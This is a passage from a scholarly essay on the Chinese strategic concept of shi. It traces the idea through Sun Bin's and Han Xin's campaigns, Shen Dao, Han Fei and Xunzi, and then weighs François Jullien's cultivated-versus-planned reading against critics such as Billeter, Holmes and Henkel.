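| Terrain | *Ji* of terrain: ten men hold a pass against a thousand | Shi of terrain: one man holds a pass against a thousand |
| The enemy's condition | No separate heading | Shi of circumstance: the enemy is tired, hungry, frozen or disorganized |
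| Spying and deception | *Ji* of affairs: spies, raids, and quarrels between the enemy's ruler and his ministers | *Quan* of knowledge: spies, ambushes and a hidden form |
| Equipment and drill | *Ji* of force: sound vehicles, practiced men and horses | *Quan* of affairs: tight formations whose parts don't get in each other's way |

Zhou observes that these writers use *ji*, shi and *quan* almost interchangeably. The headings are also inexact, since "affairs" means subversion in one list and drill in the other. Nor should the figures be read as measurements, since the pass needs ten defenders in the *Wuzi* and one in the *Huainanzi*.

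The *Huainanzi* differs most from the *Wuzi* in treating the enemy's condition as a separate kind of shi. A general who uses it pushes the enemy where he is unsteady and squeezes him where he is spread thin. This advantage comes entirely from the enemy's weakness, and it disappears once his troops have eaten and slept.

### Guiling and Maling

Sima Qian describes two campaigns in which Sun Bin first weakened the army of Wei and then fought it. Around 354 BC Wei was attacking the state of Zhao, and Zhao asked Qi for help. Tian Ji, the Qi commander, wanted to march straight to Zhao. Sun Bin replied that nobody separates two fighters by joining in the fight. He advised striking at what was empty, so that the enemy, with his form blocked and his shi checked, would break off by himself.

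Wei's best soldiers were wearing themselves out abroad, and only the old and weak remained at home. Sun Bin therefore recommended a quick march on Daliang, the capital of Wei. The Wei army left the Zhao capital to save its own, and Qi defeated it at Guiling.

Every step before the battle built the advantage. Wei itself had created the empty place by sending its best men away. The threat to Daliang then forced a tired army to march home, toward an enemy that had already chosen where to go. The battle used this advantage, and Sima Qian describes the fighting in only a few words.

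Thirteen years later Wei attacked Han, and Qi marched on Daliang again. In *Sūn Bìn 孙膑 Defeats the Army of Wèi*, a modern retelling, Sun Bin promised to help Han in order to encourage its soldiers, but planned to wait until the fighting had tired the Wei army. Sima Qian's biography leaves this step out. When the Wei general Pang Juan turned back to defend his country, the Qi army had already crossed the border.

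Sun Bin planned a different ending for the second march on Daliang, though repeating the march seems to break Sun Tzu's rule against using the same tactic twice. He reminded Tian Ji that the soldiers of Wei thought the men of Qi were cowards, and said that a good fighter goes along with the enemy's shi and guides it to his own advantage. Sun Bin cut the number of his campfires from 100,000 to 50,000 and then to 30,000. Pang was so sure that the men of Qi were deserting that he left his infantry behind and hurried on with his light troops, covering two days' distance in one.

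The trick with the fires thus accomplished Sun Tzu's third step by leading Pang to divide his own army and exhaust the part he kept. Qi completed its advantage by choosing the narrow road at Maling and hiding ten thousand crossbowmen beside it. The light that Pang struck at the inscribed tree released that advantage by signaling them to shoot. The Qi army then destroyed the rest of his forces and captured the crown prince of Wei.

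The outline of the two campaigns is more believable than the details. Sima Qian wrote more than two centuries later, and nobody in the Qi army could have heard Pang rejoicing over the dwindling fires. If only three men shared each fire, the first night's fires would have served 300,000 men, a figure that is either part of the bluff or an exaggeration. Giles suspects that the story of Pang having Sun Bin's feet cut off may have been invented to explain the name Bin, which refers to such a punishment.

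In *The Capture of Pang Juan*, a bamboo text from Yinqueshan, Sun Bin captures Pang at Guiling, thirteen years before Pang dies at Maling in Sima Qian's account. Pang may have gone free and resumed his command, or one account may have put his downfall in the wrong battle.

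## Position set against courage, talent and virtue

Sun Bin's hidden crossbowmen at Maling needed little courage to win. In the fifth chapter of the *Art of War*, Sun Tzu states the general principle that a good fighter looks for victory in shi and does not demand it of his men, so he can choose suitable people and rely on shi.

Zhou thinks the general should view personal qualities impersonally, as one more condition he can use, which is not the same as contempt for them. Such a general has no more reason to scold a timid soldier than to scold a square stone for not rolling, so he looks for a better place to put the soldier.

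Sun Tzu seems to go further when he writes that cowardice comes from courage, and that both are a matter of shi. Li Quan, an eighth-century commentator, took this to mean that cowards become brave when their army has shi, and brave men become cowards when the army loses it. Giles thought the line was about pretence, and that an army feigning fear must have plenty of energy in reserve. The next sentences support Giles's reading, since they explain how to move an enemy by showing him a form he will respond to. But Li Quan's idea doesn't depend on this line, because Sun Tzu argues for it at length in the eleventh chapter.

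### Death ground

The eleventh chapter lists nine kinds of ground and distinguishes several of them by their effect on soldiers. On "dispersive" ground, which is in their own country, men slip away to their families. Deep in enemy territory, with many walled towns behind them, they hold together. On death ground, an army survives only by fighting at once.

Sun Tzu says that soldiers on death ground, with nowhere to go, will show the courage of Zhuan Zhu and Cao Gui. Zhuan Zhu killed a king of Wu with a dagger hidden in a cooked fish, and Cao was famous for holding a duke of Qi at knifepoint until the duke promised to return conquered land. The soldiers are farmers, and their position makes them act bravely without giving them the characters of such men. They want wealth and long life as much as anyone else, and Sun Tzu writes that on the day they get their orders, those sitting up weep onto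 their collars and those lying down have tears running across their cheeks.

Soldiers fight because of what each man can expect from running. If the road home is open, a soldier who runs early has a good chance of living, especially if his comrades stay and hold up the enemy. If he thinks they are about to run too, he can expect to face the enemy alone if he stays. Running is therefore safer for him whatever the others do, and each of them can reason the same way. The whole army can run even if every man in it would rather they all stood and fought.

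Soldiers with a river at their backs can't save themselves by running, so fighting is each man's best chance, and he can see that the same is true of everyone beside him. Sun Tzu compares such soldiers to men of Wu and Yue crossing a river in the same boat. The men hate each other, but if a storm hits them, they help each other like a left and a right hand. He adds that soldiers in this position are alert without being drilled and loyal without an oath.

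The general has to arrange all this. Sun Tzu says he should lead his men up to a height and kick away the ladder, keep his plans from them, and drive them like a flock of sheep. But he also needs them fit to fight, so Sun Tzu tells him to plunder rich country for food and not to tire them out.

Putting troops on death ground also works only if the enemy attacks. In *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a novel about the wars of the third century AD, the general Ma Su camps on a hilltop. A colleague warns him that the enemy could cut off his water. Ma quotes Sun Tzu on death ground and says that thirst would only make his men fight harder. The enemy surrounds the hill and waits, and Ma's thirsty soldiers begin to desert. The quotation is probably the novelist's invention, but the real Ma Su did lose his water supply on a hill in 228 and was then defeated.

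An enemy can also reopen the way out. In the seventh chapter, Sun Tzu advises a general who has surrounded an army to leave it a gap. Du Mu explained that the men inside should believe there is a road to safety, so that they don't fight with the courage of despair, and that the general can then crush them. In the eleventh chapter, Sun Tzu advises the trapped general to block the gap himself.

### Han Xin at Jingxing

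The most famous test of the idea came late in 205 BC, during the civil war after the fall of the Qin dynasty. Han Xin, a general of the kingdom of Han, was crossing the Taihang Mountains to attack the kingdom of Zhao. He had about 30,000 men, many of them inexperienced, because the king of Han had taken most of his best soldiers for another front. Chen Yu, the Zhao commander, was waiting on the plain beyond Jingxing Pass with a claimed 200,000 men.

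Li Zuoju, one of Chen's advisers, urged him to block the pass and cut Han Xin off from his supplies. Chen refused, because he thought it dishonorable and unnecessary to use tricks against so small a force. Han Xin entered the mountains only after his spies had reported the refusal. His plan, as Sima Qian tells it, went as follows:

1. At night he sent 2,000 light cavalry along a mountain track to hide near the Zhao camp, each with a red Han flag.
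2. Before dawn he sent 10,000 men through the pass to line up with their backs to a river. The Zhao soldiers laughed at them.
3. After daybreak he came out with the commander's flags and drums, fought for a while, then pretended to flee to the river.
4. The Zhao army left its camp to chase him. The cavalry rode in and replaced the Zhao flags with their own.
5. The men at the river held on. When the Zhao soldiers gave up and turned back, they saw red flags over their camp and panicked, and Han Xin's troops attacked them from both sides.

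Chen Yu died in the rout. At the feast afterwards, Han Xin's officers reminded him that, according to the books on war, a general should keep hills behind him and water in front. Han Xin answered that his plan was in the books too, and quoted Sun Tzu's line that men live because their general has put them on death ground. He said he had never had the chance to win the loyalty of trained troops, so leading these men was like driving a market crowd into battle. If he had left them a way to escape, they would all have run. In Sima Qian's Chinese, Han Xin says that shi compelled him to put them on death ground.

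He explains why the men at the river stayed, but not why they won. Without the cavalry, they numbered at most 28,000 against 200,000. To win by fighting alone, each man would have had to be worth about seven of the enemy under Lanchester's linear rule, or about 51 under the square law. Fear of drowning could not have made them that effective. But the river protected their flanks, so only part of the Zhao army could reach them at once, and they only had to hold out until the flags went up.

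The panic of the Zhao soldiers also fits the eleventh chapter. They were on dispersive ground, since they were in their own country with open land around them. They had also lost their camp, and an army in that position will probably run if it can still get home.

The evidence has limits because Sima Qian wrote about a century later and may well have polished the speech. Generals who tried the same tactic and lost were also less likely to be remembered, whereas this success is still recalled in a common Chinese saying, "fighting with one's back to the river".

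If the story is roughly true, the army became more dangerous because its soldiers had fewer options at the river than they would have had on an open road. But Han Xin had kept an option for himself by hiding 2,000 horsemen from the enemy. If he had sent every man to the river, he would have been relying on the Zhao army to give up first.

### One ruler and many subjects

Han Xin had to lead men he couldn't trust, but only for one morning, while a king has to do so for his whole reign. Shen Dao, a fourth-century BC political thinker at the Jixia Academy in Qi, compared a ruler and his ministers to the two sides of a balance, where one side is heavy only when the other is light. In another fragment he writes that the many inevitably prevail over the few, which makes it hard to see how one ruler keeps power over so many subjects.

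He did not think family feeling could solve this. Distant relatives gather around a rich family, he observed, while brothers in a poor one go their separate ways because there isn't enough to share. He did not expect much from talent either. Li Zhu, famous for his eyesight, could see the tip of a hair from more than a hundred paces, but he could not judge depth through a foot of water. Even if the ruler were the wisest man in the country, he would wear himself out trying to look after everyone, and would then be no use to them.

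Shen Dao argues that a ruler needs help from something outside himself. Even the sage king Yu could not judge a tiny weight by hand, but anyone can measure it with a balance. Because of shi, a tiny weight sinks in deep water while a huge load floats in a boat. Position works in the same way. As a commoner, the sage Yao could not have kept order among his neighbors, while the tyrant Jie, as king, was able to throw the whole world into disorder.

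Shen Dao adds that a weak crossbow can shoot high if its bolt rides the wind, and that people carry out an unworthy ruler's orders because he has the help of "the many". Zhou takes "the many" to be the ruler's subjects, who carry him as water carries a boat. Yoshida (2012), in *The Theory of "Shih" 勢 by Han Fei*, objects that this reading is circular, since people would then obey the ruler because people help him. He takes "the many" as an abstract surplus of weight, which the ruler gets from his position.

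A chapter of the *Han Feizi*, a later book on statecraft, supports Zhou. In the Chinese text of *Han Feizi 韓非子* on Chinese Notes, even Yao, with all his wisdom, can achieve nothing great without the help of many people, and the words for "many people" can only mean human beings. The chapter's other example is the strongman Wu Huo, who could lift an enormous load but not himself, because shi was against him.

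The circle is also less of a problem than Yoshida thinks. A subject may obey because he expects everyone else to obey and doesn't want to be the only rebel, much as each man at the river could count on his neighbors to fight. If so, a ruler's position consists partly of what his subjects expect one another to do, and he can lose it quickly when their expectations change.

Scholars disagree about whether Shen Dao cared much about shi. Soon-ja Yang points out that the word appears only twice in the standard reconstruction of his fragments, while *fa* (laws and fixed standards) appears much more often. She thinks later readers have relied too much on Han Fei, who made him the champion of shi. Zhou replies that word counts are a poor measure of an idea's importance. He thinks two other fragments, about the sea drawing water away from the mountains and the Yellow River rushing through a gorge,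 are about shi without using the word. The standard reconstruction also leaves out the fragment about the boat, which does use the word.

This reply is only partly convincing. The boat fragment survives in a seventh-century encyclopedia, and one editor assigned it to the *Han Feizi*, which has a very similar passage. Zhou says only that nobody has shown it to be spurious. Early evidence for Yang's view also comes from Xunzi, a Confucian who taught at the same academy in the third century BC. He complained that Shen Dao was so preoccupied with *fa* that he failed to see the value of worthy men. In the same list, he made the complaint about shi against a different man, Shen Buhai. Shen Dao evidently thought that a ruler should rely on outside help more than on his own gifts, but he may not have called this help shi.

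### The debate in the Han Feizi

Han Fei, who died in 233 BC, was the main heir of these writers on statecraft. The fortieth chapter of the *Han Feizi* is a debate about shi that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, defends and improves Shen Dao's ideas. It opens with Shen Dao's argument that a king without his throne is like a flying dragon or a soaring snake when the sky clears. Without the clouds and mist they ride on, they are no better than earthworms.

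A critic then replies that the dragon must also have some talent of its own, because an earthworm can't ride the clouds however thick they are. His more serious complaint is that shi is equally useful to good and bad rulers. Since bad men are much more common than good ones, it will do more harm than good, and giving it to them is like giving wings to a tiger. Jie and another tyrant, Zhou, exhausted their people to build towers and ponds, but as commoners they would have been executed after their first crime.

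Yoshida notices that the critic's two points conflict. If an unworthy ruler can't use shi, just as worms can't ride clouds, there's no reason to fear him. The second point, that an unworthy ruler with shi is dangerous, is the one worth keeping, since Shen Dao had already granted that Jie could ruin the world from the throne.

Han Fei answers by distinguishing two kinds of shi. The first comes from circumstance. If a sage happens to inherit the throne, even ten tyrants could not bring disorder, and if a tyrant inherits it, even ten sages could not bring order. Nobody can arrange this, so Han Fei sees little to say about it. He is concerned with the shi that people set up, which in practice means law backed by rewards and punishments.

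He then tells of a man selling weapons who boasts that nothing can pierce his shield and that his spear can pierce anything. Someone asks what would happen if he tried the spear on the shield. (The modern Chinese word for "contradiction" is literally "spear-shield".) Han Fei thinks that rule by worth and rule by shi are just as incompatible, because nobody can restrain the worthy, while shi restrains everything.

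Yoshida, following earlier Japanese critics, says the two boasts do not contradict each other until someone sets the spear against the shield. That seems too strict, since "anything" already includes the shield. The weak point is the comparison, because it isn't clear why nobody can restrain a worthy man, or why a worthy minister couldn't work under a strong law.

Han Fei's best argument starts from how rare exceptional rulers are. He says that sages and tyrants appear once in a thousand generations and that nearly all rulers fall in between. A middling ruler who holds to the law and keeps his position will have order, and one who abandons them will have disorder. A state that waits for a sage will have a thousand generations of disorder for one of order, while a state that relies on law and position will have the reverse. Han Fei compares waiting for a sage to letting a drowning man wait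 for a champion swimmer from distant Yue. He compares the middling ruler to an average driver, who can cover a thousand li in a day if he has good horses, a solid carriage and a relay station every 50 li.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for a sage, but it answers the critic only if most rulers stay middling once they have power. The critic says that shi feeds the hearts of tigers and wolves, which suggests it can make an ordinary man worse. Yoshida thinks Han Fei never deals with this danger. In Han Fei's system the ruler makes the law himself, and nothing settles whether he has to obey it. Law and position help an average ruler govern, as relay stations help an average driver go fast, but they don't control what he uses his power for.

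Scholars disagree about who is speaking in this debate. Most think the critic is a Confucian, real or invented, and the last speaker is Han Fei. The editor Chen Qiyou argued that the critic is Han Fei himself and that the reply was a hostile reader's note that copyists mistook for part of the text. Yoshida prefers the view that the chapter records an argument within Han Fei's own school. He points out that a Confucian like Xunzi would not have treated shi as a tool that any ruler could pick up, whether or not people accepted him.

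Han Fei also wanted shi to last, whereas Sun Tzu expected it to change with the enemy. A general needs his advantage only for the length of a battle, but a ruler's must withstand ministers who have years to study it. Liao (2025), in *韓非方案失敗了嗎？*, draws on François Jullien to describe Han Fei's project as an attempt to fix changing shi in place and use technique to secure the ruler's position. Liao grants that the theory has flaws but denies that history proves the project must fail, since ambitious rulers can keep repairing the system.

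### Xunzi's united people

Xunzi argued against shi in a debate on warfare before the king of Zhao. His opponent, the Lord of Linwu, said that surprise, deception and the advantage gained from shi are what matter in war, and that they had made Sun Tzu invincible. Xunzi answered that the basis of all warfare is to unite the people. He said that just as the great archer Yi could not hit a small target with a badly adjusted bow, even the best kings could not be sure of winning if their people were not attached to them.

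Xunzi argued that tricks work only on armies whose leaders and men have drifted apart. A tyrant may get lucky and deceive another tyrant, but attacking a good king is like throwing eggs at a rock, because the king's people will defend him as a man's arms protect his head. The image is close to Sun Tzu's grindstone and egg, but for Xunzi the people's loyalty determines which side is weaker.

Xunzi's argument is partly plausible even in Sun Tzu's terms. A united people gives the enemy fewer ministers to bribe, fewer deserters to question and fewer quarrels to encourage. But a general with a united army still may not know which road the enemy will take, and loyal soldiers can walk into an ambush. If Xunzi replied that any army that falls for a trick was not truly united, no battle could disprove his claim.

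Unity also looks more like a source of shi than an alternative to it. Yoshida quotes another chapter in which Xunzi says that shi follows a ruler when people submit to him and leaves him when they don't. Sun Tzu would probably not have objected, since he tells generals to begin their comparison of the two sides before a war by asking which ruler has his people of one mind with him.

A position can also create unity. The men of Wu and Yue had none until the storm hit their boat, and Han Xin's recruits had little until they reached the river. Xunzi saw the same thing in the state of Qin, where he said people could gain nothing from their rulers except by fighting. This put the whole population on something like death ground. Xunzi admitted that Qin's soldiers were better than those of its rivals, and that its victories over four generations were not due to luck.

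Xunzi's real disagreement with the Lord of Linwu is about how long such unity lasts. He thought soldiers who fight for rewards are like hired laborers, and that Qin lived in constant fear of its neighbors combining against it. Qin had conquered all of them by 221 BC, which Xunzi would not have predicted, but it fell within fifteen years.

According to Sima Qian, the revolt against Qin began in 209 BC, when rain delayed about 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post. The penalty for arriving late was death. Their leaders reasoned that they would die whether they ran away or rebelled, so they might as well rebel. The leaders or the historian may have exaggerated the penalty, because Qin statutes found by archaeologists in 1975 impose only a fine on laborers who arrive late. If the story is right, Qin's threat of execution gave the rebels the desperate courage that Sun Tzu describes.

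## Whether shi is cultivated or planned

Shi can come about by accident or by design. Qin's officials presumably never meant to turn the delayed conscripts of 209 BC into rebels, but Han Xin deliberately left his recruits nowhere to run. Modern readers disagree about whether Sun Tzu's general is more like a farmer, who helps along something that is already growing, or an engineer, who designs a device and builds it.

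François Jullien has made the best-known case that shi is cultivated. He thinks a Chinese strategist looks for a tendency already present in a situation, nurtures it and lets the result follow, while a European strategist draws up a model of what he wants and imposes it on the world.

### Jullien's two strategists

In *The Propensity of Things*, Jullien (1995) traces the word shi from the Warring States to the eighteenth century and asks how it can refer to both a static arrangement and the movement that comes out of it. He concludes, as quoted in a review of the book, that shi is a potential that "originates not in human initiative" but results from how things are arranged.

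In *A Treatise on Efficacy*, Jullien (2004) used this idea to compare Sun Tzu and the *Guiguzi*, a manual of persuasion for diplomats, with Machiavelli and Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War* in the early nineteenth century. According to a 2006 review by the philosopher Jeremy Henkel, Jullien thinks the belief in a created world led Europeans to expect an intention behind things, and so to put theory before practice. Aristotle described a person who first identifies his end and then reasons back to the means available now. Jullien finds Clausewitz still thinking this way more than two thousand years later. The method worked well in the sciences but badly against other people.

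Jullien's contrast between goal and consequence is about the direction in which a general reasons. If two generals want the same town, one might set a date for the assault and work back from it to the number of ladders he needs. The other might notice that the garrison is short of grain, close the road and wait until the town surrenders, on a day he did not choose. The surrender is a consequence of the garrison's hunger, which he found and made worse. But the second general also wanted the town from the start, so the contrast seems to concern methods more than aims.

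Jullien distinguishes action from transformation by how change happens. An action occurs at one moment and place, where everybody can see and resist it. A transformation is slow and spread out, and people notice it late or never. Jullien's strategist prefers to intervene "upstream", before events have gathered speed and while a small effort is enough. The ambush at Maling combined transformation and action. Over several nights, Sun Bin's dwindling campfires changed what Pang Juan believed, and then ten thousand crossbowmen shot at once.

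Clausewitz's general treats time as an opponent, because delay brings surprises that upset his plan, and he always needs some luck. Jullien's Chinese general has time on his side, and luck plays no part because he does not enter the battlefield until victory is certain.

### The farmer and the well sweep

Jullien connects this way of acting with *wu wei*, which literally means "not acting" but does not imply idleness. The phrase is especially common in the *Daodejing*, the best-known Daoist classic. As Henkel explains it, a person who practices wu wei sees himself as part of the world and doesn't try to force it from outside.

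A former US Marine officer, writing in The Conversation, makes the same connection and illustrates it with a story from Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC. A man from the state of Song worried that his grain was growing too slowly, so he pulled on each shoot. He went home worn out and told his family he had been helping the grain grow. His son ran to the field and found the shoots withered.

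Mencius was writing about moral character, which he thought people should neither neglect nor hurry. He criticized farmers who don't weed as well as the one who pulled on his sprouts. This fits Jullien's reading, in which the general also has plenty to do, as long as he does it early. Shortly before the story, Mencius quotes a saying from Qi, Sun Bin's own state, that riding shi is better than being clever, and waiting for the season is better than having a hoe. People in that period evidently did compare using shi with farming. But Mencius quotes the saying to argue that a good king could easily unite the world in such bad times. He also thought that experts in war deserved the heaviest punishment, which makes him an odd guide to Sun Tzu.

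The evidence for a Daoist connection is thinner. The former Marine concedes that the phrase wu wei does not appear in the *Art of War*, and assumes that readers of the time would have made the link themselves. The standard text of the *Daodejing* contains the word shi only once, in a line about shi completing things after they have taken form (xing). Two silk manuscripts from a tomb sealed in 168 BC have "vessel" instead, so the line may not originally have mentioned shi.

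If shi worked like a lever, as Zhou thinks, some Daoists would have found it distasteful. He opens his study with a passage from the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic. An old gardener is watering his plants with a jar when a disciple of Confucius recommends a well sweep, a pivoting beam with a heavy end that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener knows about the machine but would be ashamed to use it, because he has heard that people who have mechanical devices end up with mechanical minds.

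### Counting rods in the temple

The first chapter of the *Art of War* is awkward for Jullien's account because Sun Tzu's general begins by calculating. Before the war, in the ancestral temple, he compares the two sides on seven points, including their rulers, generals, training, terrain and system of rewards, and keeps score with counting rods. Sun Tzu writes that a general with many rods wins and one with few loses, and asks what hope there is for one with none.

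Once the ruler has accepted the calculation, the general makes shi to support it in the field. The verb for "make" is *wei*, the same *wei* that *wu wei* negates.

Jullien has an answer to part of this. French reading notes on the *Treatise*, published by the business school EGE, explain that his general rules out a fixed plan but does evaluate the forces on each side beforehand. In a later work quoted in *Obliquity (vs Frontality)*, Jullien calls the result a "diagram" of the situation's potential, which shows where the enemy is firm and where he has gaps. This is a fair description of the seven comparisons, which assess the two sides without setting a route or a date.

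This description fits the next part of Sun Tzu's text less well, where he lists ways to deceive the enemy, such as baiting him if he is greedy and annoying him if he has a temper. A general who baits an enemy has already decided where he wants the enemy to go and worked backward to what would make him go there. Jullien's other Chinese example, the diplomat in the *Guiguzi*, raises the same problem. He draws out a ruler's desires and plays on them until the ruler makes, apparently by himself, the decision the diplomat wanted. The method is indirect, but the diplomat must have had that decision in mind from the start.

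Sun Tzu's brief explanation of shi in this chapter allows both readings. It roughly means that shi is controlling *quan* by following advantage. The verb for "following" (*yin*) fits the view that shi is cultivated, while the verb for "controlling" (*zhi*) fits the view that it is planned. *Quan* can mean the lever, or weighing a situation to decide when to depart from a rule. Giles chose the second sense and translated the line as advice to modify one's plans when circumstances are favorable, which presupposes that the general already has plans.

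A little later, Sun Tzu says that nobody can pass these methods on in advance. Giles read this as a warning not to leak secrets. Cao Cao, the warlord who wrote the oldest surviving commentary, also explained the verb as "leak", but he added that an army has no constant shi and has to change when it meets the enemy. On that view, even a general with no secrets couldn't say beforehand exactly what he would do. This is the chapter's best support for Jullien.

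The fourth chapter is just as mixed. The chain of measurements from farmland to victory is a model in Jullien's sense, since an official could work through it at a desk without seeing either army. But Sun Tzu also says that good fighters first make themselves impossible to beat, then wait until the enemy can be beaten. He concludes that one can know how to win without being able to make victory happen. In the sixth chapter, however, after explaining how to divide an enemy, he says victory can be made.

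Giles quotes the commentator Zhang Yu on this apparent contradiction. Zhang thought the fourth chapter is about an enemy who is fully prepared, and the sixth about one who doesn't know when or where he will have to fight. This seems right, and it makes the choice between cultivating and planning depend partly on the opponent, because a general can lead a careless enemy into a mistake but can only wait for a careful enemy to make one.

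The fourth chapter also limits Jullien's claim about certainty. A general who fights only when he is sure to win will rarely lose, but he may wait for years without getting a chance, and whether one comes still depends partly on luck. Delay can also hurt him. In the second chapter, Sun Tzu says that no state has ever profited from a long war, and describes how a drawn-out campaign blunts the army and empties the treasury until the neighbors attack.

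One line in the eleventh chapter can support either side of the debate, depending on a single character. In the usual text, which is better attested, Sun Tzu tells the general both to follow the ink line, as a carpenter does, and to adapt to the enemy until he can decide the battle. Jia Lin, a Tang dynasty commentator, read a similar character meaning "scrape away", so that the general discards the line. Giles preferred the sense of Jia's version but admitted that it had very little textual support.

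The practice of famous generals doesn't support Jullien either, though he can cite Sun Bin's advice to go along with the enemy's shi and guide it. Sun Bin had a definite goal at Maling, where he wrote on a tree that Pang Juan would die beneath it. Han Xin also planned ahead, sending out his cavalry with flags to raise in the enemy's camp once the enemy had left it.

In many early Chinese texts, the commander resembles a sage because he studies details that others overlook, and so foresees events before they take definite shape (Galvany 2015, *Signs, Clues and Traces*). A strategist needs this skill whether he cultivates shi or plans it, though he will act differently on what he sees.

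The oldest uses of the word include planting a tree, which relies on the tree's growth, and setting a net, a device designed in full by the person who sets it. The word's history therefore doesn't settle whether shi is cultivated or planned. Even Jullien's vocabulary is divided, since he uses *dispositif* for the working side of shi, which his translator, Janet Lloyd, renders as "setup".

### What Clausewitz thought a plan was for

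Jullien's argument depends on reading Clausewitz as a planner whose plans treat the situation as fixed. The Taiwanese philosopher Kai-Yuan Cheng summarizes this side of the argument in *在當代脈絡下反思「勢與定律」* ("Rethinking 'shi and laws' in a contemporary context"). On this view, a theory of war should find laws that cover numbers, training, weapons and supply, so that anyone who knows the starting conditions can deduce the result. Clausewitz saw that too many other things affect a battle for any such theory to be complete. On Jullien's reading, he concluded that war by its nature departs from the model, but he still could not think about war without a model.

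Terence Holmes argued against this kind of reading in 2007. He thinks Clausewitz believed a plan must try to predict the enemy's reactions and include them. Commentators usually stress the chaotic side of *On War*, in which the enemy reacts and friction (the countless small things that go wrong) slows everything down. They infer that the enemy's reactions are bound to wreck any plan. Clausewitz knew that friction makes every plan extremely hard to carry out, and according to Holmes that is why he developed his idea of military genius.

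If Holmes is right, Clausewitz could plan without treating the situation as fixed, because a plan can include the enemy's likely replies. Sun Tzu does something similar when he matches a trick to each kind of enemy. In his first chapter, for example, the plan to annoy a general fails if the general doesn't react.

But Holmes's argument partly supports Jullien's claim that Clausewitz could conceive of strategy only in terms of plans, because Holmes considers planning more central to *On War* than most readers had thought. He and Jullien mainly disagree about how much a plan can contain.

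Clausewitz's chapters on defense are stronger evidence against Jullien's contrast. Clausewitz held that defense is the stronger form of war and that its distinguishing feature is waiting. In his view, time that passes unused helps the defender, who "reaps where he did not sow", an image taken from farming. He also distinguished attackers who perish by the sword from those who perish by their own exertions. He had served with the Russian army in 1812, when Napoleon marched to Moscow and lost most of his men to hunger, disease and cold, as well as to fighting. That campaign fits the *Huainanzi*'s description of the shi that comes from the enemy's exhaustion.

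Sun Tzu and Clausewitz still differ in emphasis. Clausewitz gives far more attention to the great battle, while Sun Tzu thinks it best to subdue an enemy without fighting. Two generals trained in the same school could disagree in this way about which means achieve victory with the least loss.

### The quarrel over Jullien's method

The Swiss sinologist Jean François Billeter thought Jullien went wrong before interpreting any particular text. Billeter, who was known for his work on the *Zhuangzi* and had founded the department of Chinese studies at Geneva, published a short book called *Contre François Jullien* ("Against François Jullien") in 2006. Henry Zhao, in *Contesting Confucius*, found fierce indignation on almost every page.

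Billeter accused Jullien of starting from a "myth" that China is fundamentally other. *On Jullien's Reply to Billeter's Critique* (Carpanini, 2016) quotes Billeter's point that a scholar who starts this way will develop a view of China that confirms the otherness he assumed. The choice of sources could produce this result. Comparing Sun Tzu with Clausewitz on the decisive battle will make the two traditions look far apart. If Jullien had instead compared Han Xin's flags with Clausewitz's chapters on defense, he could have portrayed Europeans as patient and the Chinese as scheming.

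Billeter also blamed the empire for the outlook that Jullien describes. According to ICDS's *How Should We Understand China?* (2020), he accepted that much Chinese thought deals in "immanence", meaning that it looks for order within the world rather than in a god or an ideal beyond it. But he argued that from the Han dynasty on, emperors and their advisers reshaped culture so that imperial rule would seem as natural as the seasons. People could then discuss how to achieve things but not what to achieve, so they became very good at adapting to circumstances. He said Jullien had mistaken this result of imperial rule for wisdom.

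This account of shi fits poorly with the dates, because military writers were using the word by the fourth century BC, well before there was an emperor. Imperial scholars did choose which books to copy and how to explain them, so Billeter may be right about why later readers found the idea appealing. His complaint that Jullien writes as if Chinese thinkers all agreed is better supported. Xunzi argued before a king against using shi in war, and the *Han Feizi* has a whole chapter debating its value in government.

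Jullien replied in a book of his own in 2007. According to Carpanini, who sympathizes with him, his main complaint was that scholars study European philosophy as the work of people trying to think, but Chinese philosophy as a by-product of political power. Jullien also argued that nobody thinks entirely alone. A person who says "I think", as Descartes did, uses a language and categories shared with a "we", so Europeans have no neutral position from which to judge the Chinese.

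Elsewhere Jullien says he speaks of "gaps" (*écarts*) between cultures rather than "differences" because differences would lock each culture into a fixed set of traits. He says every culture is plural, keeps changing, and produces dissidents against its official version. He also says he learned Chinese to read Greek better, since an outside position would free him from assumptions he had never chosen.

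The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, and it is fair to use Chinese books to question European habits, but neither point justifies particular statements about Sun Tzu. If Jullien says that Chinese strategists did without plans and predetermined goals, he is making a historical claim, and the counting rods are evidence against it regardless of what he hoped to learn about the Greeks.

Liu (2023), in *Re-Reading Zhang Taiyan against François Jullien*, takes up the political side of Billeter's case. She credits Jullien with exploring aspects of shi that nobody else had treated in depth, but thinks he fell into the cultural essentialism he wanted to avoid. His account of shi led him to believe that the Chinese never confront or resist power. She answers with a long line of critics, from Zhuangzi in the fourth century BC to Zhang Taiyan, a rebel and philosopher who wrote around the fall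 of the last dynasty.

Liu traces the mistake to Jullien's stay in China in 1974 and 1975. The government was then running a campaign that praised the Legalists (the school of Han Fei) and denounced Confucius. Jullien could get hold of only Legalist works and those of Mao and the modern writer Lu Xun. He was also reading a prisoner's memoir about how labor camps motivated their inmates. These circumstances may explain why manipulation and conformity are so prominent in his theory, but they don't refute it.

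Henkel's objections are friendlier. He defends Jullien against the charge of essentialism by quoting Jullien's remark that one culture developed further what the other left undeveloped. But he thinks Jullien reads the *Daodejing* as another *Art of War*. A general is efficient if he wins with few losses, while the *Daodejing* is about how to live and treats war as a last resort. Henkel objects that Jullien never asks what efficiency is for. Billeter had already made this complaint more harshly, saying that the empire closed off discussion of ends.

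Henkel also notes that Jullien's general seems to stand outside the situation he reads so well, as when Jullien writes of getting the situation "to tolerate us". Henkel sees the general as a player rather than a referee, since his decision to fight helps determine what happens next. This is a useful correction for shi. When Zhao She stayed behind his fortifications for 28 days, the enemy's growing confidence was a tendency in the situation, and Zhao She's own behavior was its main cause.

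### A brave man at the edge of a cliff

Cheng asks whether Western thought still fits Jullien's description of it. He grants that since Newton many Europeans have treated laws as the most basic things in nature. They explain the fall of a dropped stone by deducing it from the law of gravity and the height of the hand. Chinese observers also noticed regularities, he says, but did not suppose that laws lay behind them. They explained what a thing would do by its form and placement.

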